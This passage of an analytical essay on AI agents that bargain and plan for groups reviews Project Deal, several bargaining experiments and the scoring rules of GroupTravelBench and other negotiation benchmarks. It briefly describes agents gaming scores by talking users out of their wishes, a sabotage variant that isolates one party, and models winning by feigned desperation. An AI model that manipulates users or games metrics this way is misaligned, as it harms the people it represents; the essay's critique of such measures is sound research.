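The median price was $12, so these price differences are fairly large. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 for the same bike when Haiku did. With 186 deals among 69 people, each person took part in five or six on average, so a better agent was worth roughly $14 per person in prices alone. This may be an overestimate, since Opus agents could have found better opportunities as well as bargained harder.

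Anthropic's survey is too small to establish its conclusion that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. Only 28 people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and at least 20 of them would have had to prefer the Opus market for a statistically significant result. Even if 70% of all users preferred the stronger agent's results, a sample of 28 would include at least 20 such users only about half the time.

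The fairness ratings are also hard to interpret, because each end of the scale meant unfair to a different party. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, an agent that sold at high prices and bought at low ones would push the ratings one way when selling and the other way when buying. The average could then stay at 4 even if people noticed every bad price.

The 11 people who preferred their Haiku market weren't necessarily wrong, either. They were ranking everything they would have bought and sold, and a good price on a snowboard isn't much of a benefit to someone who already owns the same one. Getting something they wanted may have mattered more to them than $14.

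### Worse prices and missed deals

Suppose the broken bike was worth $20 to its seller and $80 to its buyer.

| Result | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold for $38 | $18 | $42 | $60 |
| Sold for $65 | $45 | $15 | $60 |
| Not sold | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The price moves $27 from one person to the other and leaves the total unchanged, but a missed deal loses the whole $60. If both sides have Opus, its advantages as seller and buyer nearly cancel out.

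Users also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. But in a mixed market an Opus agent may take a deal that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made, so this doesn't show that stronger agents raise the total number of deals. Comparing whole markets avoids this problem. The four markets averaged 195.5 deals, and the real one, where everyone had Opus, was slightly below that. Four markets are too few to settle the question, but they give no sign that many more deals happen when everyone has a stronger agent.

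Transfers still matter to the people who lose money. *Virtual Agent Economies* lists greater inequality among the risks of an economy run by agents. If stronger agents cost more, people who can afford them will gain a little from everyone else on each deal, and the people who lose have no reason to switch agents if the deals seem fair to them. Better instructions may not help much. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on how often items sold or, after accounting for the sellers' higher asking prices, on what they sold for. In Anthropic's later book market, the choice of model also mattered more than the instructions.

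With a joint plan, a group score can hide this kind of inequality or even reward it. If Ana and Ben have stronger delegates that persuade Chloe's delegate to accept the city instead of the coast, Chloe loses 3, but the total rises from 19 to 20.

### People and AI models in the same game

In a real market, nobody knows exactly what an item is worth to each person. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by telling players how much each chip is worth to them. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1 for every other colour. Players take turns offering to trade chips of one colour for chips of another, and either opponent can accept. After nine turns, the researchers pay each player the increase in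 the value of their chips. Since the researchers know all the values, they can calculate the largest total gain that leaves nobody worse off.

In the study, 216 people played the game, and groups of AI agents then played from the same starting positions. With three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Versions of a program written for the game achieved 74% to 80%. Newer language models have long since replaced the ones in this study, but its results show that similar totals can hide different behaviour.

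People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes in trades that would have lost them money, and other copies of the same model usually accepted these offers. A delegate that bargained like this could do badly for its user against a tougher opponent. The study couldn't measure how badly, because people and AI agents never played in the same group.

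Human players also miss profitable trades because they tend to swap equal numbers of chips. Suppose a green chip is worth $0.50 to both Ana and Ben, while a blue chip is worth $0.60 to Ana and $0.90 to Ben. If Ben offers one green chip for each blue one, Ana would lose $0.10 per chip, so she refuses. If he offers four green chips for three blue ones, she gains $0.20 and he gains $0.70.

Players didn't seem to notice when their groups captured a smaller share of the possible gain. That share fell as the number of colours rose from two to four, but players' satisfaction and confidence in their performance didn't differ significantly. They may have had no reason to be less satisfied, since a smaller share of a larger possible gain can be just as much money.

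### Adviser, coach or delegate

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, used the same game to study what happens when people get help from AI. Their results cover 243 people in 81 groups of three. Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each:

- An *adviser* recommended a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A *coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted.
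- A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player couldn't change or veto it.

All three kinds of help ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players decided each turn whether to use it. After the games, they said which kind they would choose if they played again.

| Help available | Group's share of the largest possible gain | Players who would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| None (earlier experiment) | 53.7% | 21% |
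| Adviser | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% |

The players' favourite kind of help therefore added least to the group's earnings. But the delegate's lead of 8.4 percentage points over groups without AI is uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help.

The figure for groups without AI comes from the experiment by Qian and colleagues, in which people played only two games. In the new experiment, groups averaged about 56% in their first two games and 61% in their third. That rise may be chance, but if it reflects practice, it accounts for about 2 points of each condition's lead over groups without AI, enough to eliminate the adviser's lead and most of the coach's. The gap of 7.8 points between the delegate and the adviser is more trustworthy, because the same people played with both in random order.

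### How much people filtered out

Zhu and colleagues attribute this gap to a "human filter": people ignored or weakened the AI's good proposals. In games with the adviser, completed trades created an average total gain of $3.20 when the proposer had used AI and $2.68 when they hadn't. Players asked the adviser for help with 55% of their offers. They changed 29% of its recommendations before submitting them, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 30.5% of coach users changed an offer after hearing the feedback, and players kept their first decision to accept or reject an offer 96% of the time.

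The trades themselves suggest that this filter explains only a small part of the gap.

| Games | AI-assisted trades | Average total gain | Trades proposed by hand | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 158 | $3.20 | 157 | $2.68 |
| Delegate | 160 | $3.29 | 186 | $3.11 |

AI-assisted trades were almost as numerous and valuable with the adviser as with the delegate. About 88% of the difference between the two came from trades that people proposed by hand, calculated by multiplying the averages by the number of trades. Players used the adviser for 55% of their offers, compared with 49% for the delegate, so they weren't ignoring the adviser more.

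Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' offers improved the whole market, including for people who didn't use them. But the adviser's offers were nearly as good and had no such effect. They also suggest that skilled bargainers may have preferred to play by hand when the only alternative was a delegate. In the delegate games, players who never used the delegate to make an offer gained slightly more than those who did. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that groups do better when delegates are available, but weaker evidence that any particular user gains by handing over control.

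Slow responses may also have made the adviser less effective. The model took 10.55 seconds on average to respond, and players had 60 seconds to make an offer. Those using the adviser or the coach had to read and consider its response in the remaining time, whereas the delegate acted on its own.

### The cost of sending an agent

Players in that experiment couldn't tell when an opponent was using AI, and they might have treated the delegate's offers differently if they had known. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) tested how people respond to the "AI" label alone. In the experiment, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen described each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but all the players were human.

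In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned £0.73 per round and those presented as human earned £0.88. From the start, players offered less to opponents they thought were AI. They also left supposed AIs out of deals more often, but worse terms in the deals supposed AIs joined accounted for about 71% of the gap. Supposed AIs earned less even when all three players agreed to the deal.

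Telling players that the AI represented a human made little difference to the gap, which was £0.148 with this description and £0.160 when the AI supposedly acted for itself. The experiment couldn't quite rule out a modest effect, though. The gap was largest, at £0.22, in groups where one supposed AI faced two humans, as Chloe's delegate would if Ana and Ben negotiated in person.

Players didn't know how the screen described them to others, so they could lose money without knowing why. Groups in which everyone had the AI label averaged £0.77 per player, close to the £0.81 in all-human groups. The label therefore seems to have mainly affected who got the money rather than how much the group earned.

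Since no AI took part, these results don't show that people earn less by using one. A good delegate might earn people more than they lose because of the label. Friends may also treat a delegate better than strangers online do, because they know the person it represents.

### Mistakes, or benefits that the payoff leaves out

People preferred the adviser even though groups earned more with the delegate. They may have misjudged which one was better for them, or they may have cared about things other than money.

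Some players who preferred the adviser probably misjudged which kind of help earned the most. Their most common reason for preferring it was its effectiveness, ahead of keeping control, but the results suggest that the other kind of help earned more. Zhu and colleagues deliberately didn't tell players how well the AI performed.

But the mistake cost players little, since access to the delegate instead of the adviser was worth about 60 cents per player in each game, judging from the average bonus of $4.50. A player could reasonably give that up to make their own decisions. One player who liked the adviser mentioned still having "full control", and those who wanted no AI mostly cited control and trust.

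Payoffs also leave out the effort a delegate saves. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort saved. People who preferred the delegate mostly said it made the game easier.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest that people made modest, equal swaps to build trust, and that a delegate pursuing the largest gain could damage relationships. Their experiment gives this idea little support, since the players were anonymous strangers who would never need one another's goodwill again. People may instead like equal swaps, or expect others to reject anything else.

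The argument is stronger when people know each other. In Project Deal, one participant wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler" by colleagues, so a low selling price may have been part of what he wanted. Another employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, a colleague's agent accepted, and the two people went through with it. Anthropic's price comparisons can't measure what that day was worth to them.

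Enjoying taking part doesn't always make up for a poor result, though. Suppose delegates would get the friends the coast, but the friends would choose the lake if they talked it over themselves. Taking part would have to be worth more than 3 to Ana and more than 1 to Ben to make up for what they lost. Chloe would gain 1 from the lake, but she dislikes arguments and might have preferred to stay out of the discussion.

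Researchers could measure the value of taking part by telling people what each kind of help earns and then asking them to choose again for real money. People who then switched to the delegate would have chosen the adviser by mistake, while those who gave up money to keep the adviser would show how much they value control. None of these experiments did this. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for an agent like theirs, but they didn't have to commit any money.

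Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the delegate acts unless the user objects within a set time. This could preserve some control without making the user decide everything, but it saves little effort if the user feels obliged to check every action. It also works only for people who are willing to object. Chloe would be more likely to veto the city if she could do it privately, before Ana and Ben started looking forward to it.

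## How tests turn group utility into a score

Tests of group agents use simulated users, whose preferences the designers already know, because nobody can look up how much a real person valued an outcome such as a weekend at the coast. A program compares the agent's final plan with those preferences. It needs one rule for turning preferences into points and another for combining different people's points. The choice of either rule can change which agent scores best.

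*GroupTravelBench*, which researchers at Renmin University of China and Alibaba released in May 2026, applies such rules to 650 trips within China. The groups have two to six members and range from couples to families with grandparents. The people are simulated, but the attractions, restaurants, hotels and fares come from real data. In 77% of the tasks, one member dislikes something another wants, and the average task has 7.5 of these conflicts.

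### From preferences to points

Each simulated user has about 23 preferences, reveals one to three of them at the start and doesn't volunteer the rest. Each preference has one of four strengths.

| Strength | Points if the plan includes the item | Points if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Must | +2 | 0 |
| Prefer | +1 | 0 |
| Avoid | −1 | 0 |
| Reject | −2 | 0 |

Going over a user's budget also costs 2 points, as does exceeding their limit on sights or active hours per day.

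The software keeps three versions of each user's preference list: the true preferences, what the agent believes them to be, and the *effective* preferences, which are the true ones plus any changes the user has agreed to. If the agent asks Chloe to fly instead of taking the train and she says yes, the software updates her effective list but doesn't notify the agent, which has to infer the change from her reply.

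The benchmark scores each run with four metrics. Completeness, group utility and fairness use these lists, while validity checks only whether the plan is feasible. For a group of $N$ users, where $u_i$ is user $i$'s points on the effective list:

$$\text{completeness} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{effective preferences that the agent recorded correctly}}{\text{all effective preferences}}$$

$$\text{group utility} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_i u_i - \sum_e (K_e - 1)\Big)$$

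$$\text{fairness} = 100 \cdot \frac{\min_i u_i}{\max_i u_i}$$

$$\text{validity} = 1 \text{ if the plan passes all nine feasibility checks, otherwise } 0$$

In the second formula, each $e$ is an occasion when the plan splits the group, and $K_e$ is the number of subgroups. Apart from this penalty, group utility is the sum rule divided by the number of users.

Suppose a plan gives Ana 3 points, Ben 5 and Chloe 1. Chloe gets 2 for a walk she insisted on and 1 for a cheap hotel, but loses 2 for a crowded market she had rejected. Group utility is 3 and fairness is 20. If Chloe skips the market while the other two go, her points rise to 3, but the group loses 1 point for splitting up. Group utility rises to 3.33 and fairness to 60.

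### What the models scored

A fifth metric, the process score, comes from a language model that judges how well the agent ran the conversation. The table lists the eight models in order of group utility. All the other scores are percentages.

| Model | Completeness | Group utility | Fairness | Valid plans | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.5 | 10.50 | 54.6 | 8 | 92.4 |
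| Qwen3.6-Max | 31 | 9.67 | 52.2 | 7 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30 | 8.81 | 45.5 | 11 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26 | 7.43 | 49.7 | 3 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31 | 7.19 | 47.9 | 1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 21 | 7.03 | 42.1 | 1 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 18 | 6.25 | 48.7 | 1 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 | 5.72 | 47.9 | 0 | 24.4 |

Much stronger models are now available, so these results are more useful for judging the metrics than for judging today's agents. The differences in group utility aren't noise, because when the researchers repeated the whole benchmark with four of the models, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.17.

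The very low validity scores depend on a strict all-or-nothing test, which fails a plan for leaving out one taxi ride between a museum and a restaurant just as it does for leaving out a hotel. Missing local transport was by far the most common error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made it about 42,000 times in 1,950 plans, or more than 20 times per plan on average. Travellers could fix most of these gaps with a map on their phones, but a missing hotel or a museum visit planned for after closing time would be harder to fix.

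Group utility doesn't account for these errors. An attraction earns its points even if the plan gives the group no way to reach it, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro can have the highest utility with only 8% of its plans valid. A feasible plan can also suit the user badly, as *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark for planning one person's trip, found with somewhat newer models. The best score for satisfying a simulated user was GPT-5.4's 0.52, which the paper counts as weak.

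Completeness measures how many of the users' real preferences the agent recorded, but not how many false ones it added. An agent could raise its completeness score by guessing that everyone likes the ten most popular sights.

### Why the fairness ratio misleads

*GroupTravelBench* concludes from its fairness scores that no model can distribute utility equitably. But the instructions explain the points to the agent and tell it to maximise the total across all users. An agent that follows them is using the sum rule, which sends Chloe to the city in the trip example. Low fairness scores may therefore reflect that goal as much as any lack of ability.

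Like any measure of equality, the ratio also has the weakness that an agent could raise its fairness score by removing things the best-off user enjoys and giving nobody anything in return. The ratio gives Park a perfect 100, ahead of Lake's 83, Coast's 44 and City's 10.

A plan's fairness score can be low even when everyone gets all they asked for. Suppose Ana's list is worth up to 24 points and Chloe's 12, because Ana named more sights and dishes. A plan that includes everything on both lists scores 50 for fairness, about what most of the models got. To reach 100, the agent would have to ignore half of Ana's wishes.

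Negative utilities cause stranger results, and the published formula has no rule for them. If Ana has 2 points and Chloe has −2, fairness is −100. If Ana gains 8 points and Chloe stays at −2, fairness rises to −20. If both are below zero, with Ana at −1 and Chloe at −4, fairness is 400, and it rises to 600 if Chloe falls to −6. If the better-off user has exactly 0, the formula divides by zero. Treating negative utilities as zero in the code would prevent some of these results, but it would also hide how badly the plan treated Chloe. Negative totals are probably uncommon, since users average 6 to 10 points, but they occur in the cases where a fairness measure matters most.

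Group size affects the ratio too, because the lowest and highest of six numbers are usually further apart than two numbers are. Fairness fell from about 75 in groups of two to about 35 in groups of six, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of coordinating more people. But if each user's points were a random number between 5 and 15, fairness would average about 72 for pairs and 48 for groups of six, so more than half of the observed fall could happen without agents treating anyone worse.

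The ratio barely separates good models from bad ones, either. Qwen3-4B, which came last on utility, has exactly the same fairness score as GPT-5.1.

A better method would be to divide each user's points by the most that user could have got, then report the lowest of these shares. Ana and Chloe would both score 100% when they get everything on their lists, however long the lists are. Park would no longer beat Lake, because the lowest share can't be higher under a plan that is worse for everyone.

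### What the points encourage

Longer preference lists also distort group utility by giving the people who have them more weight. If Ana has ten "musts" and Chloe has three, the agent can earn up to 20 points by satisfying Ana but only 6 by satisfying Chloe. The prompt that generated the users limits this effect by specifying two to four preferences in each major category, but real people differ far more in how much they say.

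The scoring also allows trade-offs that few people would accept. A plan loses 2 points for exceeding Chloe's budget, whether by 10 yuan or 5,000, and gains 2 points for including a single dish she said she must try. A plan she can't afford can therefore score as well as one that stays within her budget but leaves out the dish.

Splitting a group in two once lowers group utility by half as much as meeting one more "must" for one person raises it. In a group of four, the split subtracts 0.25 and the extra "must" adds 0.5. The ratio is the same for every group size, so a split raises group utility overall whenever it satisfies one extra "must" for anybody. Splits also don't directly affect the fairness formula, so an agent can use them to raise fairness without any penalty to the fairness score.

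The benchmark requires everyone to stay in the same hotels and travel between cities together, which prevents the agent from planning entirely separate holidays. But the penalty is the same for a couple on a romantic weekend as for two colleagues who would happily spend the afternoon apart. Ana, Ben and Chloe are going away mainly to see each other, so an afternoon apart might be a greater loss to them than any museum visit could make up for. A designer would have to include time together among each user's preferences to measure this.

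### Talking users out of their wishes

Because the program uses effective preferences, an agent can raise its score by persuading users to relax their preferences. Suppose the old town is a must-see for Ana and Ben, but Chloe has rejected it. If the group goes, Ana and Ben get 2 points each and Chloe loses 2. If the agent first gets Chloe to drop her objection, her −2 becomes 0 and group utility rises by 0.67, even though the group visits the same place and Chloe may dislike it just as much.

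Replacing one wish with another can earn even more credit. If Ben says he must take the train, a plan with a flight earns him nothing. If he agrees to fly, the software can replace "train" with "flight" on his list, and the flight now earns the full 2 points. The score is the same whether Ben gets the train he originally wanted or gives it up.

Scoring this way is defensible because people change their minds when they learn that the train takes nine hours, and friends often give something up willingly. A score that used only the original lists would penalise an agent for arranging a compromise that everybody accepted. But agreement is weak evidence of satisfaction, because the designers decide in advance which simulated users can compromise, and those users then agree when the agent asks, up to two times each.

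So far the effect on the results has been small. DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained the most compromises, at 0.65 per task. If each added 2 points, they would raise its group utility by about 0.3 in a typical group of four, while its lead over GPT-5.1 was 3.3. About two-thirds of tasks had no compromise. The problem would be more serious if developers trained agents on this score, because the agents could learn that persuading users is easier than planning for them.

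The program already stores the original and effective lists, so it could score every plan against both. If a plan scores 4 on Chloe's original list and 8 on her effective list, it depends heavily on what she gave up, and someone should check why she agreed to give it up.

### Pleasant conversations and good plans

An *outcome metric* scores the final plan, while a *process metric* scores how the agent conducted the conversation or negotiation. GPT-5.1 has the second-highest process score but ranks fifth on group utility, an outcome metric. It talked with users for 8.9 rounds on average, the most of any model, yet recorded only 31% of their preferences.

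The judge rates five things from 1 to 5: whether the agent invented facts, how it used its tools, how it talked to users, how it handled conflicts and whether the plan suits human needs such as rest. Its instructions leave exact preference matching to the program. An agent can therefore earn a high process score by asking polite, well-aimed questions, even if it asks too few or uses the answers poorly.

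Qwen3.6-Max averaged only 2.2 rounds of conversation and got a process score of 57.6, but it ranked second on group utility. Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model than GPT-5.1, averaged half a round and still scored 6.25 points per user, which makes GPT-5.1's 7.19 look less impressive. An agent can get a fair number of points by guessing, because many users like famous sights and local food, and agents lose no points for an unmet "must".

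The researchers checked the judge against three human annotators on 100 conversations. The judge's scores differed from an individual annotator's by 0.77 points on average, while the annotators differed from the median of their own three scores by 0.62. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one of the three annotators' scores is always the median and counts as having no error. Two annotators chosen at random differed by 1.24 points on average, twice the reported figure, so the judge was closer to a typical annotator than the annotators were to each other. The size of that difference also means that people disagree a lot about what a well-run group conversation looks like.

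Process metrics are still useful for detecting an agent that gets a good plan by inventing prices or ignoring a quiet member, and for helping developers find what to fix. But a good process score doesn't make up for a bad trip, so it should be reported alongside the outcome metrics rather than averaged with them.

### Comparing a plan with the best possible one

GPT-5.1 scored 6.44 on the benchmark's easy tasks and 7.79 on its hard ones. The hard tasks involve longer trips to more cities, which offer more chances to earn points, so the higher score probably doesn't mean that it planned better. A raw score of 7 can therefore be good for one trip and poor for another.

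*Normalisation* corrects for this by dividing the gain over the fallback by the largest gain that any plan could achieve. If $W$ is the group's score under some rule, $d$ is the fallback and $a^*$ is the best plan, then plan $a$ scores

$$100 \cdot \frac{W(a) - W(d)}{W(a^*) - W(d)}$$

A score of 0 means that the group might as well have stayed home, and 100 means that it couldn't have done better. For the friends' trip, the results are:

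| Trip | Sum | Nash product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 100 | 42 | 20 |
| Coast | 95 | 100 | 80 |
| Lake | 80 | 69 | 100 |
| Park | 30 | 4 | 40 |

Designers still have to choose a rule after normalising, since City can score anything from 20 to 100 depending on which they choose. The score also depends on how they write the rule. Taking the cube root of the Nash product never changes which trip wins, but it raises City's score from 42 to 75. A score of "75% of the best possible result" therefore means little without the formula.

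The open-ended trips in *GroupTravelBench* lack both numbers that normalisation requires, the score of a fallback and the score of the best plan. There is no fallback because users can't refuse a plan, and the conversation ends as soon as the agent submits one. The best plan is extremely hard to find. The data cover about 100,000 attractions in 155 cities, or roughly 645 per city. Choosing 12 attractions in one such city to visit in order gives more than $10^{33}$ possibilities, before adding meals, hotels and trains. A program could ignore sights that nobody mentioned, but it would still have to account for opening hours, travel times, ways of splitting the group and the compromises that users might accept.

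As a rough substitute, designers can add up every positive point on the users' lists, which gives a maximum that no plan can exceed. But conflicts and limited time usually keep plans from reaching this total, so even an excellent plan would get a mediocre score. Another rough substitute is to compare each plan with the best that any system has found so far, but then old scores change whenever someone finds a better plan.

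The alternative is to build a task small enough to solve exactly. MAMUBench does this with jobs competing for a fixed allowance. An earlier example is the "Mediation" task in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023). Two people in different cities want to fly to the same place and arrive at about the same time. Each has 30 flights to choose from, so a computer can score all 900 combinations.

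The assistant sees both people's flights and work calendars but not their private appointments, and it doesn't know which meetings matter most. It chats with each person separately and proposes a pair of flights, which both must accept. The test adds up the cost of the tickets, the importance of missed meetings and the gap between arrival times, using weights the researchers generated in advance, and places the total on a scale from the worst possible pair of flights to the best.

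People playing the assistant scored close to 100%. GPT-3, a now outdated language model from 2020, scored lower despite having longer conversations. It sometimes made a proposal after asking only one of the two people what they wanted.

Scores look better when zero is set at the worst option than when it is set at the fallback. Some of the 900 combinations will be absurd, such as an expensive flight that arrives two days late and makes the traveller miss every meeting, so even a careless choice gets a decent score. Lin and colleagues also report the score of a random proposal, which lets readers see how much an assistant adds. Their score is still a sum across travellers, so a pair of flights that is wonderful for one and poor for the other can score well.

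### Finding out where the value went

A normalised score shows how much the group lost but not why. If a test also records what the agent believed, what it proposed and what the group finally did, researchers can divide the loss into three parts.

Suppose testers run the friends' shared agent ten times and score it by the Nash product. In five runs the agent learns everyone's preferences correctly. In the other five it estimates City's value to Chloe as 4 instead of 1, so City looks like the best trip. In two of the five runs with correct preferences, it miscalculates and proposes Lake instead of Coast. In two of the five runs in which it proposes City, the friends argue for so long that they stay home.

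| Result used | Average product | Loss from the step above |
|---|---|---|
| Best trip according to the true preferences | 216 | |
| Best trip according to the agent's beliefs | 153 | 63, from missing preferences |
| Trip that the agent proposed | 139.8 | 13.2, from poor planning |
| What the friends actually did | 121.8 | 18, from failed agreement |

The second row is the average of five trips to the coast, scored at 216 each, and five to the city, scored at 90 each. The friends get 56% of the best possible product, and most of the loss comes from what the agent didn't know about Chloe. A developer should therefore improve the questions the agent asks before working on its calculations.

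The parts aren't fully independent. Both arguments followed a proposal to go to the city, so better information about Chloe might have prevented them too. Mistakes can also cancel out. If the agent wrongly believed that Chloe liked the city but then miscalculated and proposed the coast, the table would show a planning "loss" of −126. It is therefore best to look at individual runs as well as averages, and to test the agent with perfect information.

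Lin and colleagues did something close to this last test. They gave GPT-3 the first 50% or 75% of a conversation between two people and had copies of the model finish it. In another version, they gave it everything except the final proposal and made it choose immediately. The people had found nearly perfect flights after the same conversations, so the conversations contained most of the necessary information. GPT-3 did much better than random but didn't improve when it saw more of the conversation, which suggests its main problem in this task was working out the best pair of flights. In Anthropic's book market, by contrast, missing information about users accounted for most of the shortfall.

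*GroupTravelBench* calls preference coverage the main difference between the models it tested, but its results don't clearly support this. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Max both recorded 31% of preferences, yet Qwen3.6-Max earned 2.5 more points per user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recorded twice as many preferences as Qwen3.6-Max but earned only 0.8 more points per user. Group utility correlated strongly (about 0.85) with how often a model used its tools to look things up. Some of the differences in group utility may therefore come from how thoroughly the models planned, though eight models are too few to be sure.

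Completeness is also a poor guide to how much missing preferences lower a plan's score. It counts a forgotten dislike of temples the same whether the plan includes five temples or none. A more informative test would run the same model twice, once with its own notes and once with the true lists of preferences, and compare the plans' scores. Researchers could then see how many points the model lost by failing to learn preferences, even without knowing the best possible trip.

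### Reporting everyone's result

Most of these problems are easier to spot if a test reports each user's utility alongside the group score. For the coast, the utilities are 9 for Ana, 6 for Ben and 4 for Chloe. Readers can use these numbers to calculate the total, the Nash product or the lowest utility, but they can't work out the individual utilities from a total of 19.

A test with hundreds of groups can't print every profile, but it can report how many people did badly. *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026) simulated 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict. In each meeting, three travellers discussed an itinerary and decided by majority vote. A language model then rated each traveller's satisfaction from 1 to 10.

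| Travellers' preferences | Meetings ending in consensus | Average satisfaction | Travellers rated 4 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100% | 8.93 | 0.7% |
| Mixed | 100% | 8.39 | 1.3% |
| Conflicting | 94% | 7.13 | 11.3% |

The averages suggest that conflict made the trips somewhat less enjoyable, but the number of badly served travellers rose from 1 in 150 to 17 in 150 (last column). The consensus rate barely reflects this increase. In one meeting, the other two travellers repeatedly rejected proposals from a participant named Elena, and one urged her to wrap things up. She agreed to the plan, but her satisfaction with it afterwards was 3 out of 10.

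The ratings come from a model judging simulated people, so the percentages may not hold for real groups. A test with real users could report the same measures, and also how many people ended up below their fallback and how much of their utility depended on wishes they had given up.

A profile should also record who was worst off. The friends may think it fair if a different person does worst each time, but probably not if it is always Chloe. Kikuta rotated the travellers through the speaking order and found that, when preferences conflicted, groups accepted fewer proposals from whoever spoke first. *GroupTravelBench* gives its users roles such as grandmother, teenager or the single friend travelling with a couple. Researchers could use these roles to check whether agents regularly plan trips that suit the parents and leave the grandmother with the fewest points.

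## What existing benchmarks leave out

*GroupTravelBench* has flaws, but it requires an agent to find out what several people want and scores how well the plan serves the whole group. Most tests of agents that deal with several parties skip one or both of these steps. Some give each agent a list of numerical preferences to negotiate with. Others give the agents a common goal, so they have nothing to negotiate.

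### Six parties and an airport

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) turns a classroom exercise into a benchmark called LLM-Deliberation. Six agents represent parties such as the developer, a funder and environmentalists, who all have a stake in a project such as an airport. They have to settle five issues, which gives 720 possible deals. Each agent knows how many points every option is worth to its own party and the lowest total the party will accept. A whole deal can be worth up to 100 points to a party.

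After 24 turns of discussion, the developer proposes a final deal. It succeeds if it satisfies at least five parties, including the developer and the funder. Only about 55 of the 720 deals meet this condition.

With the best prompt, agents running on GPT-4, the strongest model tested, succeeded in 81% of games but satisfied all six parties in only 33%. In 48% of games, then, the benchmark recorded a success although one party got less than its minimum. By this standard, a weekend in the city would be a success if five friends enjoyed it and the sixth, who wasn't paying for it, would rather have stayed at home.

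Abdelnabi and colleagues also report a collective score, the average of all six parties' points, which ranks deals in the same order as the sum rule. In one variant, they tell an agent to sabotage the talks and isolate one party by pushing for deals that this party would oppose but others might support. Few negotiation tests check for this kind of sabotage, though it is an obvious risk whenever a majority can outvote someone.

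The results depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4 succeeded in only 15% of games when it had to work through every step the researchers suggested. It succeeded in 81% when they no longer had it calculate its score for earlier proposals or list three candidate deals. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a later reproduction of the benchmark that raised a similar concern, that the choice of model and set-up could affect results enough to make studies hard to compare.

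### Two parties and a price

Most negotiation benchmarks involve only two parties. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) introduced an early one, NegotiationArena, in which pairs of models bargain in scenarios such as splitting a sum of money. GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested. Models could win substantially more often by pretending to be desperate or acting aggressively.

Reaching a deal is no longer very hard for AI models. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), models tried to sell packages of car options to simulated buyers, who could accept, refuse, counter or walk away. The models knew each buyer's age and income group but not how much the buyer would pay. They reached a deal more than 99% of the time.

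| Seller | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Random baseline | $6,572 |
| Best language model | $6,749 |
| Simple program that makes concessions | $14,774 |

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 13 agents that each played 1,800 negotiations. The strongest models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the gain they won and how well they judged the other side. The main score multiplies an agent's deal rate by its average share of the gain when it makes a deal. An agent that closes every deal and gets 40% of the gain therefore scores the same as one that closes half and gets 80% of the gain on those deals.

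Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tried to measure what people value in a buyer's agent. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine market settings, including monopolies and sellers with a bad reputation, and most settings allow deception. They asked 180 people to compare pairs of negotiations and fitted a score to their choices:

$$\text{score} = 1.01\,\frac{m - p}{m - c} + 0.88\,\frac{s - p}{s - c} + 1.10\,r$$

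Here $p$ is the final price, $m$ is the most the buyer would pay, $c$ is the seller's cost, $s$ is the seller's first asking price, and $r$ measures how closely the purchase resembles what the buyer wanted. This score predicted people's choices with an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

But the formula can reward a purchase that leaves the buyer no better off. Suppose a camera costs the seller 400, the seller asks for 550, and the buyer would pay at most 500. If the buyer pays 500 for exactly the right camera, the score is 1.40 out of 3, although the camera is worth no more than 500 to them. That limit already reflects how well the camera suits the buyer, so the formula's last term counts the match a second time. The 180 people were also judging other people's purchases rather than their own.

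Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026) describes research on which of five leading models bargains best, but doesn't name the study, the models or the winner. Its figures match those from the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, in which o3 was the most successful seller, so it may well describe that study.

### Agents with nothing to disagree about

In *CooperBench*, two coding agents each add a feature to the same piece of software, and both features have to work. The agents succeed on only about 25% of tasks, even though neither has a reason to oppose the other. The benchmark tests coordination, so an agent that passed it might still be unable to settle a conflict between people's preferences, such as the choice between the city and the lake.

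*PeopleJoin* (2025) comes closer to everyday office work. One user asks a question, and the agent has to work out which colleagues have the relevant information and collect it from them. The colleagues have no stake in what the agent does with that information.

### The benchmarks compared

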